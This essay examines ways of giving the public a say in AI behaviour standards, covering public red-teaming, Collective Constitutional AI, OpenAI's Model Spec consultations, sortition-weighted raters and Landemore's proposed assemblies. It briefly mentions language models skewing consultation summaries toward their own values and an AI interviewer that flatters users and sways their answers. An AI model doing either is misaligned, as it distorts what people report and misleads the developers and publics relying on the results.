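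John Dewey agreed that inquiry is work for experts, but objected that experts can't know what other people need unless those people tell them. He called a government of experts whom the masses cannot inform an oligarchy. He thought citizens could do without the experts' skills as long as they could judge how the experts' findings bear on their common concerns. He also expected different publics to want different things, and thought democracy should bring those conflicts into the open.

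A waiter can't design a reward model, but he knows how a false accusation of theft affects someone who lives on tips, which an engineer might never think to ask about. Lippmann could reply that the waiter should judge the developer by its results rather than help set the rules. The disagreement is about whether the public should help define the problem or only react to other people's solutions.

Developers faced a version of this choice in 2023, when the public began to take part in red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. That August, leading developers let visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, try to make their language models misbehave. Researchers who interviewed 28 people involved in red-teaming found that they usually had two roles in mind for the public. One was to provide reports that help the developer improve the model. The other was to discuss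 what the model should do and hold its makers to account.

Suppose a visitor gets a model to give the wrong closing time for a polling station. The developer can add the question to a test set and train the model to answer it correctly. The visitor's neighbours might want to discuss why the company released a model that gives voting advice, and who should be held responsible if somebody misses the chance to vote because of it. Correcting the model and settling these questions are separate tasks, and neither retraining nor a public meeting would do both.

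### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write rules for a chatbot, then fine-tuned a language model on them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe this model was the first to be trained on principles gathered from the public in this way.

Their 1,002 participants matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, though not by race, which their survey company couldn't track. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to begin with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants then wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper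 gives an average of 34 votes per person, but that appears to be the number per statement.)

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They ranked these by what Polis calls group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other, and gave each statement a score:

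score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group supports it. It scores only 0.475 if 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group support it, even though that is almost four fifths of all participants. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% to reach the resulting cutoff of 0.723.

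This rule protects a large minority much better than pooled ratings do, but it only finds what people already agree on and leaves contested questions to the developer. Suppose Polis had sorted the students who want to know how to pay for college into those who qualify for a Pell Grant and those who don't. If 90% of each group votes for the answer that suits it, "always mention the grants" scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and so does "leave the grants out". The constitution would include neither statement, and the model's other training would determine what the students are told. The rule also doesn't protect a small minority. If 2% of each group rejects a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.96.

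Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did as well as the second on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the first tended to reframe the question positively where the second refused. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore takes the lower bias as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate.

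The experiment supports that only weakly. The two constitutions differed in many ways, including how often they repeated an idea, and any of these differences could have affected the bias scores. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. They did show, for the first time, that a developer can turn a public vote into training data without making the model noticeably less capable.

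### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI took a different approach in 2025. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four answers to each prompt on a sensitive subject, explained their choices, and scored criteria for a good answer. They did not have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

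OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This isn't quite the same as agreeing with the Spec, because the ranking model had previously trained on human preference data and might have matched the participants to some extent whatever the Spec said. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

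OpenAI's researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company then reviewed internally. OpenAI adopted some of them. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), these included new wording on political content, but OpenAI did not adopt others, such as proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica.

These refusals are defensible. Each participant judged a few answers at a time, and OpenAI points out that someone who accepts one piece of erotica hasn't weighed children's safety or users' emotional dependence. Similarly, one tailored political message may look harmless, but millions of them could manipulate an election. The exercise therefore missed the same wider effects that ordinary ratings miss, and company staff used their own judgment to account for them. OpenAI also didn't show the final proposals to the participants,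 who might have rejected its reading of their views.

The participants' written criteria are more informative than their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 criteria, covering 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer without moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context.

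The researchers also made a short version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For the prompt about Senegal, it has no criterion on religion but includes a criterion that the model should mention gender equality, which some participants who wanted only the economics would have opposed. In a follow-up study with 982 people, the full version correctly predicted the order of 75% of pairs in the crowd's average ranking, and the short version 76%. The short version therefore works about as well for a developer that wants to please the average participant. But the similar scores also show that this test can't detect the loss of minority views, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views.

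### Drawing raters by lot

A developer can also keep collecting ratings but change who gives them. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the group resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to the 1,394 people who rated answers for PRISM.

Suppose half of a population has a degree, but a pool of 1,000 raters contains 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates. A panel of 100 needs 50 of each, so a graduate has a 5.6% chance of selection and a non-graduate has a 50% chance. Sana and colleagues set quotas for seven characteristics at once, including age, religion and education, to match American adults. Of the many lotteries that can meet these quotas, they use the one that gives the least likely rater the highest possible chance of selection,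 then does the same for the next least likely, and so on.

They used the lottery in two ways. What they call the hard panel is a single draw of 145 people, and training uses only those people's ratings. The soft panel keeps everyone's ratings but weights each rater by her chance of selection, so in the example a non-graduate counts nine times as much as a graduate. To see how the methods are related, let π_i be rater i's chance of joining a panel of k people, and L_i the average training loss on her ratings. Averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, the loss is

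(1/k) × Σ π_i L_i

because she sits on a share π_i of the panels and makes up 1/k of each. Training on the soft panel minimises exactly this quantity.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model and tested them against the 75 principles that the American public had produced for Huang and colleagues. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

| Comparison | Wins for the first model |
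|---|---|
| Hard panel against all PRISM raters | 61.8% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's own American sample | 57.6% |
| Soft panel against all PRISM raters | 52.0% |

Sana and colleagues credit representative raters with bringing a model closer to the public's values, but several details suggest that something else contributed. If a balanced mix of raters explained the gain, the soft panel should have achieved most of it, since it has the same objective as the hard panel on average. Only 56 of the hard panel's 145 members were in the United States, yet it beat PRISM's American sample on American principles. Both of Polis's opinion groups supported those principles, so who did the rating should have mattered relatively little.

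The hard panel's model was also trained on its data about 20 times over, compared with twice for the model trained on everyone's data. Retraining it for fewer steps narrowed the gaps slightly but didn't change the order of the models, so repetition isn't the whole explanation. The main comparison had no panel of 145 people drawn without quotas, which would have shown more clearly what the quotas contributed. No people judged the answers.

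Even a perfectly representative panel would improve only the mix of raters. Pooling its ratings would still let the majority of students, who don't need the grants, outvote those who do.

### Polls, deliberation and the power to decide

In all of these exercises, people gave their views separately. On Polis they could vote on one another's statements, but OpenAI didn't show participants the criteria that others had written. Political theorists would call this polling, which records what people think now. In deliberation, people first hear evidence and respond to one another's reasons. Neither gives people power over the outcome, because that power depends on what the organiser is obliged to do with the result.

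Interviews with a very large number of people are still a poll. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the conversations with 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers, and Claude then sorted the responses. The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted help to do better work, and 9% mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease and poverty.

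This was a consultation of volunteers who all used Claude and had no vote on how it behaves. But follow-up questions brought out things that a rating can't. Some people first asked for automated emails and, when the interviewer asked why, said they wanted more time with their families.

Surveys of users alone can miss how much other people worry about AI. At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) also had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI. Of those who never used it, 70% worried about AI displacing jobs, compared with 54% of those who used it every day at work.

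Large-scale deliberation also has precedents. Landemore recounts that in 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, this time on generative AI, each with over 1,000 people. Topics included how open a chatbot should be with its users and how long a company should keep their data. Gardels reports that the state of California is also using its online deliberation platform to discuss how AI affects work.

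In such a group, the restaurant's owner could explain to the user the harm a false accusation does. But Landemore has put the upper limit for real deliberation at between a few dozen and a few hundred people, which is why large forums divide into groups that never hear one another. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* considers whether language models could ease this problem by helping people with diverse views find common ground. It concludes that the idea is promising but needs much more work before anyone can rely on it.

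Deliberation leads to decisions only if somebody with power has agreed to act. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters ended it in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate unfiltered, but he rejected some and his government weakened others. No AI company has promised as much. OpenAI reviewed its participants' views internally, and Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution internally, three years after its experiment with the public.

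### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, who advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, wants companies to go much further. Her ideal would be citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one. Because she fears that AI may change the world before such a process could finish, her 2026 essay proposes starting with something faster and correcting it later:

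1. Within months, chatbots ask people around the world what AI should do and never do, and language models draft a short statement of what most would accept. The organisers can report regions separately, so that real disagreements stay visible.
2. People deliberate online with one another, with AI facilitators, and test, enrich or replace the first draft.
3. Local and national assemblies debate the main issues, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly confirms, amends or replaces the earlier texts.

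AI companies would run the first tier, because only they can reach so many people at once. Governments would have to fund the assemblies and commit to acting on the results, and the United Nations would convene the last assembly. The final document would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore expects it to gain influence as governments and campaigners cite it. She also thinks those who refused to take part would face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or favourable deals on chips.

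She concedes that the first draft would rest on an unrepresentative part of humanity, though the same was true of early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. She also concedes that language models might skew the summary towards their own values, which The Economist found to be far from most people's. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would at least leave a record of the positions they abandoned.

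That wouldn't remove the conflict of interest in the first tier. A company would use its own product to ask people what the product should be forbidden to do, and to summarise their answers. An interviewer that flatters its users, or asks about hopes before fears, could change the answers without anyone intending it. The first draft might also be hard to replace, because it would already exist while the assemblies were still looking for funding. Outsiders could reduce both risks by writing the questions and checking the summaries against a sample of the original conversations.

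### Who takes part, and for how long do their answers hold?

Whoever organises public input has to decide which people to ask. Anthropic chose American adults, OpenAI chose people who read English, and the interviews were with Claude's users. Each choice leaves out people whom the models affect. A global sample isn't always better, because people in Norway have little stake in how an assistant explains American student grants. For a rule about accusing restaurant staff, it would make sense to give staff extra places, but a developer that selects people by their stake can also use that selection to get the result it wants.

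These trials also give some support to Lippmann's objection. Huang and colleagues turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Yet the people excluded may live with a model's effects for years. Deliberation can help by giving participants time and briefings, but whoever writes the briefings gains influence. Participants also end up better informed than the population they were chosen to resemble, so their conclusions may surprise everyone else.

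Dewey's position is stronger when organisers ask about needs and harms rather than technical rules. The people Anthropic interviewed could say that they had lost a job to AI without understanding how models are trained.

The results of any single exercise also go out of date as opinion changes, and new abilities can make them incomplete. Huang and colleagues, for example, removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because their model had no means of doing so. An agent with access to email does, but the 2023 constitution can't guide it on this because the public never voted on the statement. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey of Americans regularly, and Landemore wants Meta to turn its forums into a permanent institution. Repetition would catch such changes, provided that the organisers also let participants raise new questions.

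*AI and Democratic Publics* makes the more basic criticism that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on random selection and deliberation and neglected lasting publics. An assembly disbands after its last session, but a trade union of restaurant workers can notice a year later that a developer has ignored the assembly's advice and organise a boycott.

### Leaving it to developers, users or the law

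Perhaps developers should write the standard themselves and answer for it. They know what training can achieve, and they can correct a mistake within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI publishes the Spec so that outsiders can tell whether bad behaviour is a mistake or intended. This arrangement resembles Lippmann's, in which experts write the rules and the public reacts.

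Users' choices can settle much of the rest. OpenAI divides its rules into a small set that nobody can override, mostly to prevent serious harm, and a larger set of defaults. A user can usually have the assistant insult him or change its tone, so no assembly needs to vote on either. Someone who still objects can switch to a competitor, which may put more pressure on a company than a survey it can ignore. But switching doesn't protect people affected by someone else's assistant, such as a waiter who is the subject of a review it wrote.

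In another example from the Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant is supposed to help, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to demand an ethical justification first. The company's products could harm many people who never spoke to the assistant, but legislatures have already debated tobacco and allow companies to sell it under heavy regulation. It is hard to see why a developer, or a thousand people in a survey, should use an assistant to impose a stricter rule than voters have imposed through their representatives.

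That is a strong argument for relying on law where it exists. Laws bind every developer, protect people who never use AI, and come from lawmakers whom voters can remove. Americans seem to want government involved. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said government should have a role in developing and regulating AI, and 47% put legal liability for harm among the three best ways to make sure AI serves humanity. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Only 20% trusted the federal government to decide, while 43% trusted independent experts.

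Liability could also help the waiter more directly than public input would. If a review falsely accuses him of theft and he loses his job, he can go to court without having sat on any panel, although he would have to find out who wrote the review and persuade a judge that the developer shares the blame. The law would help the council that receives 50,000 letters making the same three arguments much less, because each letter is legal and nobody has a claim for damages. A legislature may take years to notice the problem, while a panel that included a few council clerks could describe it in an afternoon.
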